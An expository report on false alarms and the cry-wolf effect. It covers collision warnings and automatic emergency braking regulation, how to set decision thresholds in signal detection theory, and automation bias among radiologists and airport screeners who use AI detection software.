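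The alarms came far more often than they would on the road. Participants with the third system had 12 false alarms in at most 16 miles. Lees and Lee cite a field test in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles and had 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, 12 false alarms would take about 2,700 miles, and drivers might have forgotten the first before they heard the last. The researchers also warn that drivers may find nuisance alarms annoying over a longer period.

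Song and Wolfe cite later experiments by Naujoks and colleagues and by Kaß and colleagues as further evidence that unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false alarms do, and that people rate systems that give unnecessary alarms more favourably than systems that give false ones.

### Warnings that drivers ignored

Song and Wolfe tested a simpler warning, three short beeps played with clips of real dashcam footage. In their first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and drivers had to indicate whether it was on the left or the right. In the main block, a fifth of the clips had no beeps, but the beeps never sounded without a hazard.

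Drivers responded faster with these warnings than without them, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second late. On average, drivers responded 77 milliseconds after the hazard began when the beeps came half a second before it, and 289 milliseconds after when the beeps and the hazard began together. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

The second experiment added false alarms. Forty-eight new drivers watched clips, half of which contained a hazard, and reported any hazard they saw. The presence or absence of beeps was correct in 80% of clips for one group and 50% for the other, so the beeps gave the second group no information. Neither group detected hazards measurably faster or more accurately with the beeps. In a Bayesian analysis, the accuracy results were about 19 times as likely if the beeps had no effect as if they had one, and the response-time results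 were about 12 times as likely.

It made sense for drivers to ignore the beeps that were right half the time. It is more surprising that they ignored the beeps that were right 80% of the time, since these raised the chance of a hazard from 50% to 80%. But drivers were already about 93% accurate, so they had little room to improve. The beeps did have some effect, as drivers who heard a false alarm were quicker to report that the clip was safe.

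False alarms may not be the only reason the benefit disappeared. In the second experiment, hazards were also less common, and drivers had to detect a hazard before locating it. A better comparison would change only the number of false alarms.

Song and Wolfe suggest that people might tolerate only so many false alarms in a session. Their participants had at least 20, while some simulator studies that found no loss of compliance had eight or fewer. They also point out that a simulated drive is continuous, so a driver can connect a false alarm with something on the road and interpret it as a nuisance alarm more easily than someone watching a clip of a few seconds can.

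### When the car is already driving

The balance between false alarms and misses changes when the car drives itself and asks a person to take over in difficult situations. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 59 students who played Tetris in a simulated car of this kind. Over two drives, each student encountered eight situations in which the car could request a takeover, such as a deer or a cyclist ahead. One group got eight correct requests, the second got four correct requests and four false alarms, and the third got four correct requests and four misses, where the car failed to make a request.

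Students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds. Ratings averaged 7.97 with correct requests, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses, and only the misses lowered trust significantly.

We would expect this, given the consequences of each error. A false request meant pausing a game, while a miss meant the car was heading for a hazard without warning the driver, who might not be looking at the road. Drivers with an ordinary collision warning watch the road anyway, so they depend much less on its silence as a sign that the road is clear.

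The researchers had told participants about the type of error in advance, which may have softened the effect of the false alarms. But the students who experienced misses received a similar explanation, and their trust still fell.

The experiment can't show whether false alarms made students less willing to comply. The automation switched itself off after each request, and the car made an emergency stop if nobody took over in time, so even a student who thought the request was probably false had little choice but to respond. Slower responses might still have revealed a cry-wolf effect, but Ayoub and colleagues compared the groups only on trust.

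### When the car brakes by itself

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when it detects an imminent crash and the driver has braked too little or not at all. A false alarm does more harm in AEB than in a system that only warns, because the driver has no chance to ignore it.

In the simulator, drivers braked after only 35% of the false alarms and slowed by an average of 0.23 metres per second. A car that braked moderately, at 4 metres per second squared, for one second after every false alarm would slow by 4 metres per second, about 17 times as much, and a driver behind would have no reason to expect the braking.

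A driver can gradually pay less attention to an unreliable warning beep while still hearing it. With unreliable automatic braking, the driver may have to choose between accepting every activation and switching the system off. Song and Wolfe warn that frequent false alarms may lead drivers to switch off warnings too, but they don't report how many drivers do. A count of disabled systems would not show that false alarms were the cause, because drivers might have been reacting to nuisance alarms or might never have wanted the system. Researchers would need to compare switch-off rates across systems with different rates of false and nuisance alarms.

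The extra harm also raises the lowest worthwhile PPV, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), because it increases *F*, the harm from a needless response. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary beep. Beeping is then worthwhile if more than about 0.1% of beeps are correct. If unnecessary braking is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary beep, braking is worthwhile only if the PPV is above about 9%. A designer can therefore let the car beep on weak evidence and brake only on strong evidence.

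Correct automatic braking also helps more than a correct warning, because the car brakes even if the driver does nothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) have 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a final rule from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

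Much of the public evidence about needless braking concerns heavy trucks. Overdrive's *AEBs ready for prime time?* reports that NHTSA is investigating an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks after drivers complained that the brakes came on without an obstacle or warning. Land Line's *NHTSA* (2026) reports 18 complaints. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation began in May 2023 and was still active in November 2026.

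Eighteen complaints about 250,000 trucks don't show that needless braking is rare, because many drivers may not have reported it. Calculating a rate would require records of every activation and the distance the trucks travelled.

Truckers have attributed some false activations to overpass shadows and guardrails on bends. A driver who knows about a troublesome overpass could dismiss a beep there as a nuisance alarm, but knowing the cause helps much less if the truck brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes how a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made Carrie Moore's truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median. Land Line is the magazine of a truckers' association that opposes a braking mandate, so its examples are unlikely to be typical, but they show how serious a single false alarm can be.

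### Tests for false activation

NHTSA's 2024 rule requires new cars and light trucks to have both collision warning and automatic braking, originally by September 2029 for most manufacturers. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year.

*Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives* (Boigon, 2024) reports carmakers' objection to FMVSS 127. Their objection is reasonable on physical grounds. The standard requires cars to be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (The National Law Review, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). Even braking hard, at about 0.8 g, a car at that speed must start braking about 1.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle, compared with 0.7 seconds at 25 mph. In the extra second, the driver might steer away or the other vehicle might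 move, so the faster car has to brake on less certain evidence.

The rule also includes two tests for false activation, which 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview* describes. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover road trenches. In the other, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. The car passes if it does not react as if a crash were imminent.

The steel plate is a real object that the driver can see, so a warning about it might be a nuisance alarm from the driver's point of view. But US test procedures for heavy vehicles count any warning in this situation as a false positive, according to *Test Track Procedures for Heavy-Vehicle Forward Collision Warning and Automatic Emergency Braking*. A test like this measures whether the system reacts to a harmless object, regardless of what the driver understands about it.

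Two situations can't represent everything that might trigger a sensor. Even 100 successful runs over the plate would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a false-activation rate above about 3% for that plate, and they would not show how the system responds to overpass shadows. When regulators proposed similar tests for heavy trucks in 2023, they admitted that the tests "establish only a baseline" and could not eliminate false activations on the road, Land Line reported.

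The light-vehicle rule also discusses requiring vehicles to store data as an alternative to these tests. Records of activations in ordinary driving could show how often cars brake needlessly and what triggers the braking, but only if someone could tell from each record whether there had been any danger.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models' systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. NHTSA also asked for evidence on whether the mandate is practical and might reconsider it if unexpected braking poses a significant safety risk, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency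 Brakes*.

A manufacturer whose system brakes too late at high speed could lower the system's braking threshold to pass the crash-avoidance tests, but the car would then brake more often when it didn't need to. The extra two years would give manufacturers time to improve their sensors and software instead.

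## Choosing a threshold when people react to errors

A designer who can't make a detector more sensitive can still choose its threshold. The standard rule in signal detection theory sets the threshold by how much harm each kind of error does and how often it will happen. The rule assumes that people act on every alert. If false alarms make people act on fewer alerts, the best threshold may be higher than the one the rule gives.

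### The standard rule

The evidence a detector collects is usually a matter of degree, but an ordinary alert is all or nothing. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, describes decision analysis as a way to choose a threshold that suits a particular situation and purpose. Let *p* be the base rate, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The system should alert when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is higher than

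[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] × (*F* ÷ *M*)

The part in square brackets is the odds against an event before the system has any evidence, which are 99 to 1 at a base rate of 1%. If both errors were equally harmful, the system should alert only on evidence at least 99 times as likely with an event as without one. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the required ratio drops to 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99. At that threshold, with a d′ of 3, the detector has a hit rate of about 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

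A lower threshold would catch more events, but at this point each additional event caught would add about 100 false alarms, which together do as much harm as missing that event.

The rule amounts to alerting whenever the probability of an event is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*), the same cut-off an operator can use to decide whether to answer an alert they can't check. Working backwards from a threshold shows how much worse a miss is assumed to be than a false alarm. In the breast-cancer example from Swets and colleagues, doctors who follow up every woman whose probability of cancer is above 5% are treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and with a threshold of 2%, as 49 times as bad.

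The table shows the best threshold for the 10,000-case example, with a d′ of 3 and 100 real events, at different levels of harm.

| Harm from a miss, compared with a false alarm | Hits | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 times | 87 | about 310 | 22% |
| 100 times | 93 | about 670 | 12% |
| 1,000 times | 99 | about 2,310 | 4% |

By the same rule, the low threshold used in earlier sections, which gives 95 hits and 868 false alarms, is best if a miss is about 150 times as harmful as a false alarm. The higher threshold, which gives 80 hits and 153 false alarms, is best if a miss is about 14 times as harmful.

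### Counting the events people handle

The rule counts a hit as a success, but an alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, therefore analysed the alarm and the person monitoring it as one system. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that the person and the alarm together may do better than the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

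Suppose operators in the 10,000-case example can't check alerts, and nobody handles an event without one. The low threshold then leads to more events handled only if operators respond to its alerts at more than 80 ÷ 95, or about 84%, of the rate at which they respond under the higher threshold.

Suppose operators answer a random 16% of alerts at the low threshold, where the PPV is about 10%, and a random 40% at the higher one, where the PPV is about 34%. The assumed 16% is the average response rate of students in the plant simulation at a similar PPV, and the 40% is a guess.

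| | Low threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Events handled if operators answer every alert | 95 | 80 |
| Needless responses | 868 | 153 |
| Total harm | 1,368 | 2,153 |
| Events handled at the assumed response rates | 15 | 32 |
| Needless responses | 139 | 61 |
| Total harm | 8,619 | 6,861 |

Total harm is 1 for each needless response plus 100 for each event that nobody handles. If operators answer every alert, the lower threshold is clearly better. At the assumed response rates, the higher threshold is better on every measure, even though the detector itself misses four times as many events.

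The result doesn't depend much on the guess of 40%. If operators answer 16% of alerts at the low threshold, they will handle more events at the higher threshold as long as they answer more than 19% of its alerts. A meta-analysis in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) found that people complied without checking more often as the PPV rose, with a coefficient of 0.74. If that coefficient applies here as a simple slope, the response rate would rise from 16% to about 34%, and operators would handle 27 events.

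But the 16% may be far too low for a dangerous event. Students in the plant simulation lost the same number of points for either error, so they had good reason to ignore alarms that were mostly false. Operators who know that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm should answer every alert at either threshold. The table shows that getting them to answer every alert would reduce the harm much more than changing the threshold would.

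If operators check every alert and the checks are accurate, they handle 95 events at the low threshold and 80 at the higher one. The low threshold requires 963 checks instead of 233, or about 49 extra checks for each extra event. If a check takes two minutes, each extra event takes about an hour and 40 minutes to find. That time is easy to justify if the event is a tumour, but not if it is a misfiled invoice.

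A higher threshold could also lose some of the time it saves, because operators who learn of misses may start checking while the system is silent. If they checked 7.5% of the silent cases, they would make 730 extra checks, as many as the higher threshold had saved on alerts. They would find only one or two of the 20 misses, whereas they would find 15 events by making the same number of checks on the low threshold's extra alerts.

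### Adjusting the rule for lost compliance

Increasing *F* is a simple way to include people's reactions in the standard rule. Suppose the interruption from a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100. If every 50 false alarms also cause operators to ignore one true alert, each false alarm does an extra 100 ÷ 50 = 2 units of harm, so *F* is 3 instead of 1.

Tripling *F* raises the required likelihood ratio from 0.99 to 2.97. The hit rate at the best threshold falls from about 93% to 87%, and the false-alarm rate falls from about 7% to 3%. The detector finds six fewer events and gives about 360 fewer false alarms.

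This correction assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of damage, which is unlikely because many people answer nearly all alerts or nearly none. If someone answers every alert as long as at least one in five is true, extra false alarms don't reduce their compliance until the PPV drops below 20%, and then it falls sharply. A designer can avoid this assumption by testing several thresholds and comparing how many true alerts people act on at each.

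### Experiments that changed the threshold

Wickens and Colcombe's two cockpit experiments showed an advantage for a lower threshold. In each, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target while a new aircraft appeared on a traffic display every ten seconds. They also had to identify the aircraft that would come within three nautical miles. One group's warning system produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the other group's produced four times as many false alarms as misses.

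Pilots with the alarm-prone warning were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (d′ of 3.38 versus 1.89). Their average tracking error was also lower (245 versus 274), which fits the idea that fewer misses let pilots pay less attention to the traffic display. But when tracking was easy, they took about a second longer to respond, a mild cry-wolf effect.

The improvement in d′ is suspiciously large given that the two warnings had nearly the same sensitivity. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to become obvious, but they admit the improvement remains largely unexplained. The comparison is also between two experiments with only 12 pilots each, so differences between the groups could have contributed.

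Both warnings were fairly reliable by the standards of real alarms. Because about half of the aircraft were conflicts, about 78% of alerts were correct when the warning had equal false alarms and misses, and about 70% were correct when it was alarm-prone. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems for very rare events, where the PPV may be well below 50%. Their experiments therefore support lowering the threshold as long as most alerts remain true, but provide no evidence about a PPV of 10%.

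Researchers in Berlin found the opposite using the plant simulation from Manzey and colleagues' experiments. Students had to decide which containers to repair and couldn't check whether an alarm was true. Thirty per cent of the containers were faulty, and all the alarm systems had a d′ of 1.7. A system with a low threshold had a PPV of 43%, and one with a higher threshold had 69%.

These figures imply that the low-threshold system would miss about one of every 30 faulty containers and the higher-threshold system about eight of every 30. Yet students with the higher threshold let significantly fewer faulty containers through. These students all made the same number of errors, which suggests that they repaired every container with an alarm and no others. Most students with the low-threshold system answered only some of their alarms. Ignoring more than about a quarter of their true alarms would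 be enough to make them miss more than eight faults.

But the standard rule would also have favoured the higher threshold here. Students lost the same number of points for repairing a good container as for passing a faulty one, and someone who followed every alarm would have made about 39 errors per 100 containers with the low-threshold system, compared with 18 with the high-threshold one. Students with the low-threshold system could have done better by ignoring every alarm, which would have caused only 30 errors. The experiment shows that a system with more misses can lead to fewer missed events overall, but not that this would happen if a miss were much worse than a false alarm.

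### The 70% estimate

A common estimate is that an aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth using at all. The figure comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), the review collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to the share of cases the aid got right. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

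Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with a different set of 12 studies, keeping nine of the original 16 and adding three. They also used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. They estimated the crossover point at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Every harmful effect came from two studies by the same research group, the Illinois drone study and the tracking experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossover point.

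In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley later found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable improved people's ability to detect a signal, while an aid that was 60% reliable did not. This is consistent with a crossover between 60% and 85% reliability, but doesn't show exactly where it is.

Even if the 70% figure were correct, a designer couldn't use it to decide where to set the threshold, because equally reliable aids can affect performance differently. Both faulty aids in the tracking experiment were 60% reliable. In the data that Rein and colleagues compiled, the alarm-prone aid reduced performance by more than two standard deviations on both measures, while the miss-prone aid's effects ranged from a loss of one standard deviation to a small gain.

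For rare events, the 70% test is also far too easy to pass, because even a system that never alerts is right nearly all the time.

Rein and colleagues applied a 65% test to software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. The software passed when they counted all its correct rejections, which included pairs of aircraft nearly 25 nautical miles apart, but failed when they counted none. They would have preferred to judge it by its positive predictive value (PPV), but the experiments showed no reliable link between an aid's PPV and how much it helped.

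### Better evidence and easier checks

Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Better Decisions through Science*, distinguish making diagnoses more accurate from making better use of the accuracy available. Moving the threshold can only do the second. Improving accuracy helps much more where a designer can do it. If the detector in the 10,000-case example had a d′ of 4 instead of 3, it could still catch 95 events with about 92 false alarms instead of 868, which would raise the PPV from about 10% to 51%.

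People may not get the full benefit of a better detector, however. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants used an aid with a d′ of 3 that also gave a confidence level for each judgement. They still performed poorly, close to the least efficient models of how a person might combine the aid's judgement with their own. They also used the aid's information much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. This suggests a better detector needs to come with training or instructions on how much weight to give it.

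Making alerts easier to check can help even if the detector stays the same. If operators check every alert, the main harm from a false alarm is the time the check takes. Halving that time therefore halves *F*, so the designer can lower the threshold. If a miss was originally 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the new best threshold would catch about 96 events instead of 93 and give about 1,020 false alarms instead of 670. Operators would make nearly 50% more checks but spend about a quarter less time checking.

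This works only if the check is conclusive and people have time to make it. In the plant simulation, adding a third task led students to ignore most of the least reliable alarms, even though they could have checked them. Schuler's meta-analysis found that people check more as automation gets worse, so a system with more errors will also take up more of the time its users need for other work.

### Alerts that state their likelihood

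A designer can set two or more thresholds instead of one and give a different alert at each. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this in 1988 with a system that indicated how likely a signal was while people did a tracking task. They concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the demands on it. However, their experiment had only four participants.

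Using both thresholds in the 10,000-case example would split the 963 alerts into two groups:

| | Alarms | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Above the higher threshold | Between the two thresholds |
| Number | 233 | 730 |
| True | 80 | 15 |
| PPV | 34% | 2% |

A binary system with a low threshold mixes these alerts together, so an operator who ignores some of them cannot choose the ones least likely to be true.

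Another experiment with the Berlin plant simulation compared a binary system with a graded one that gave the same number of alerts. Of the 68 alerts in each block, the graded system presented 16 as alarms, 14 of which were true, and 52 as warnings. When students couldn't check, they answered about two-thirds of the binary system's alerts. Students with the graded system answered 99% of the alarms but only 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions overall.

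Other students could check the alerts. Those with the binary system checked 92% of them, while those with the graded system checked the same share of warnings but only 37% of alarms. Checking fewer alarms saved time, and students with the graded system completed more of their other work whether or not they could check. They also rated their trust in the system higher, perhaps because a false warning seems like a minor mistake when it only indicated a possible problem.

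The graded system moved the cry-wolf effect to the warnings without removing it. Students still ignored 69% of the warnings they couldn't check, and some of those warnings were true.

Graded alerts did not generally help the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study. The three-level system used "conflict" for aircraft predicted to come within three miles and "traffic" for borderline cases. When there were equal numbers of misses and false alarms, pilots tracked slightly worse with three levels than with two. With the alarm-prone setting, the visual three-level alerts slowed pilots down when tracking was difficult.

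A likely reason is that the top level was hardly more reliable than an ordinary alert. With the alarm-prone setting, 71% of "conflict" alerts were correct (30 of 42), almost the same as for the two-level warning. Pilots therefore had an extra category to think about but could not trust the most urgent one any more than before. In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, 88% of the alarms were correct.

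More alert levels don't necessarily lead people to make finer distinctions. The Berlin experiment that compared a low and a higher threshold also tested systems with two and three levels of alert. The three levels had PPVs of 88%, 50% and 18%. Ten of the 14 students with this system ignored most of the least reliable warnings, and half responded to nearly all the middle ones. In effect, they used it as a binary system with a higher threshold.

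Students using the three-level system distinguished faulty containers from good ones significantly better than students using the low-threshold binary system. The two-level version had no significant advantage. But the binary system with the higher threshold did better than both. A graded system may therefore be most useful where people can check warnings, or where regulations or fear of blame prevent a designer from raising the threshold.

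Another option is to keep an ordinary alert but tell operators how often it is correct. In Schuler's experiments, people given this kind of information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who learned from experience. The information may matter most for rare events, where an operator could wait years to see enough true alerts to estimate the PPV.

### When to keep the threshold low

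A low threshold is often right where a miss could be catastrophic, so these effects don't justify raising thresholds in general. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold in the 10,000-case example catches 99 events and gives about 2,310 false alarms. Even if lost compliance tripled the harm from each false alarm, the best threshold would catch 97 events and give about 1,350 false alarms, for a PPV of only 7%.

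The case for a low threshold is also strong if people respond to alerts equally well at either threshold. Requiring pilots to obey every collision-avoidance alarm is meant to ensure this. Trained staff with other information may not need such a rule, since air traffic controllers with more false alerts showed no clear sign of neglecting true ones. In the example, people still handle more events at the low threshold if the response rates at the two thresholds are within 16% of each other in relative terms.

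More false alarms are also acceptable when each one is quick to check. A nurse who can glance at a patient, or a security officer who can look at an X-ray image again, loses only a few seconds to a false alarm. If the event would kill people, it is worth making 49 such checks to find one more event.

When an event develops gradually, a stricter threshold may only delay the alert. If a patient's oxygen level is slowly falling, it will cross a lower alarm limit a little later, and the nurse will avoid alarms for brief dips that correct themselves. The designer must judge how much harm the delay would do. A minute may not matter for a patient whose condition is changing over hours, but it could be fatal for one who has stopped breathing.

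## AI screening and monitoring

AI software looks for tumours in medical scans, explosives in luggage and guns in school camera footage. Some users ignore its alerts, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. In medical imaging, though, the danger is often too much compliance, where doctors accept a false finding, or too much reliance, where they stop looking because the AI has marked nothing.

### Radiologists and false AI findings

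Screening software can produce far more false alarms than doctors do. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three products that look for suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays. All three had higher detection rates than the human first readers, but they produced between 65 and 147 false findings per 1,000 examinations, compared with 2 for the humans.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found that the least experienced radiologists still took false alarms from AI software seriously. Nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. They read each scan once with the software and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked something that was not an aneurysm.

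| | Up to a year of neuroradiology | Qualified radiologists | Qualified neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings rated "certainly not present", without AI | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| The same, with AI | 23% | 47% | 63% |
| Aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| The same, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Specificity per patient, without AI | 81% | 70% | 88% |
| The same, with AI | 66% | 79% | 94% |

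The least experienced readers found every aneurysm by following the AI, but they also recommended a follow-up scan for 21 of 30 false findings, compared with 9 of 30 without AI.

About 2% of people have a cerebral aneurysm. If these readers performed the same way on 10,000 ordinary scans, the AI would help them find all 200 aneurysms instead of 138. They would also wrongly report aneurysms in about 3,330 people instead of 1,860, or roughly 24 extra false reports for each extra aneurysm found. The true ratio could be much lower, because half of the scans in the experiment had a false AI finding and the drop in specificity was not statistically significant.

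The experiment did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. But many readers trusted that the developers had aimed for high sensitivity and showed little concern about what the software might miss. Average reading time also fell from 179 to 136 seconds, possibly in part because readers spent less time on arteries the AI had not marked.

Fear of blame may explain some of the compliance. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of possible legal consequences. If an aneurysm bursts after a doctor has dismissed a recorded AI finding, the doctor is in a worse position than if there had been no AI, even though the harm to the patient is the same. This gives doctors a reason to comply at a lower PPV.

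### Wrong suggestions and missing answers

Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

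Inexperienced readers chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures imply that inexperienced readers rated about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly and very experienced readers about 71%, while the suggestions alone were right for 70%. Few real systems would be right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time, so errors in practice might do less damage.

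People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label.

An improvement in overall accuracy can hide an increase in misses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students became 4.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing AI feedback on X-rays. But on the X-rays that showed disease, their accuracy fell by 3.4 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 9.6 points, twice the drop among all participants.

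One possible remedy is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds its answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was inaccurate, they were right 63% of the time without AI, 53% with its answers and 62% with selective prediction. However, selective prediction led to more missed diagnoses. Clinicians may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, as people do when an alarm stays silent.

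### How a mark draws the eye away

Software that marks a spot on an image influences where people look as well as what they decide. This matters most when the target is rare, because people already tend to miss rare targets. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

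A bright box attracts attention as soon as the image appears. A reader may look at the box, decide what is inside it and move on without looking where the cancer is. Kunar cites eye-tracking studies that support this account.

In her own experiments, Kunar trained students to look for cancers in 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained one. A red box correctly marked 60 of the cancers. Another 20 of the images with cancer had a box in the wrong place, and the remaining 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 cancer-free images also had a box, so only about one box in five was on a cancer.

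In the second experiment, students missed only 6% of correctly marked cancers when the boxes appeared with the image. They missed far more when the box was in the wrong place, and the most when there was no box. Students answered only "present" or "absent", so anyone who mistook the wrongly marked area for a cancer got credit for finding the real one. This may explain why a wrong box was better than none.

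Kunar also tried showing the boxes only after students had searched the image and given a first answer. Students then missed 21% of cancers overall, compared with 29% when the boxes were there from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Kunar recommends this order for clinics, although students missed more of the correctly marked cancers with it (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

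The overall improvement is also less certain than it looks. It came mainly from images where the box was in the wrong place, and students took only about half a second to give their second answer, so many may have accepted the box without finding the cancer. Asking them to click on the cancer would show whether they had found it.

Letting people decide when to see the boxes did not solve the problem either. Students asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than with automatic boxes (32% compared with 26%), though they raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

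### AI as a separate reader

In double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, can settle disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when AI replaced the second radiologist in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, screening found about 2% more cancers with half as many independent human reads, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. In another evaluation, AI reduced human reads by 41% and increased arbitration by 11%.

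A low AI threshold therefore creates more disagreements between the AI and the radiologist, which means more work for arbitrators. The arbitrators see the AI's false alarms, but not the cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

The same paper tested AI as the first reader, with a radiologist as the second. The AI matched the sensitivity of human first readers but gave more false alarms, and the final decisions were less accurate (80.8% compared with 85.0%). Yet when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from AI. Second readers may have expected more false alarms from the AI than from a colleague. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found.

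Double reading works best when the two readers make different mistakes, and shared software can make their mistakes more alike. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* measured radiologists' agreement on fractures in children with brittle bones. With AI, agreement on whole examinations rose from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. If agreement rose partly because the radiologists followed the same software, a second radiologist who uses it is a weaker check on the first.

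Those radiologists did correct many of the AI's errors. In 86 instances, at least five of them disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of the 76 and given a false alarm in 24. But this count leaves out any fractures that both the AI and most of the radiologists missed, so it doesn't show what share of the AI's misses the radiologists caught.

### Airport baggage

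Airport screeners have shown a clearer cry-wolf effect. Explosives detection systems put a red frame around anything in an X-ray image that might be explosive. In most countries, every bag with a frame goes to a second screener, who searches it by hand. In others, the first screener looks at the framed area and decides whether the bag needs a search.

CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes an experiment by David Huegli and colleagues that compared three simulated systems of this kind. The first resembled the systems in use at the time, the second had a higher threshold, and the third was like the first but active for only a quarter of bags.

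| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Standard system on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners with the standard system ignored about half of its true alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like harmless organic material. Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs whichever system they used, because they could recognise the parts themselves.

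Screeners accepted true alarms more often than false ones, so they were judging the images for themselves. They weren't accepting a random share of alarms, as in probability matching, even though their compliance rates were very close to the PPVs. Images of bare explosives gave them little visual information to judge by.

These hit rates and PPVs imply that about 9% of the bags in the experiment contained explosives. At real checkpoints, 1% to 2% of bags do, and almost all of these explosives are simulated ones used for training or testing. At a base rate of 1.5%, the standard system would have a PPV of about 6%, and the system with the higher threshold about 15%. The cry-wolf effect could therefore be stronger at real checkpoints than in the experiment.

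CASRA recommends that when the PPV is below 50%, airports should tell screeners to send on every bag with an alarm, or make this automatic. The newsletter also suggests that newer scanners, which may have false-alarm rates below 5%, could reduce the cry-wolf effect. But at a base rate of 1.5%, a scanner with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a PPV of only about 20%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.2% for half the alarms to be true. Better scanners still help, because searching 5% of bags appears feasible without extra staff, while searching 20% does not.

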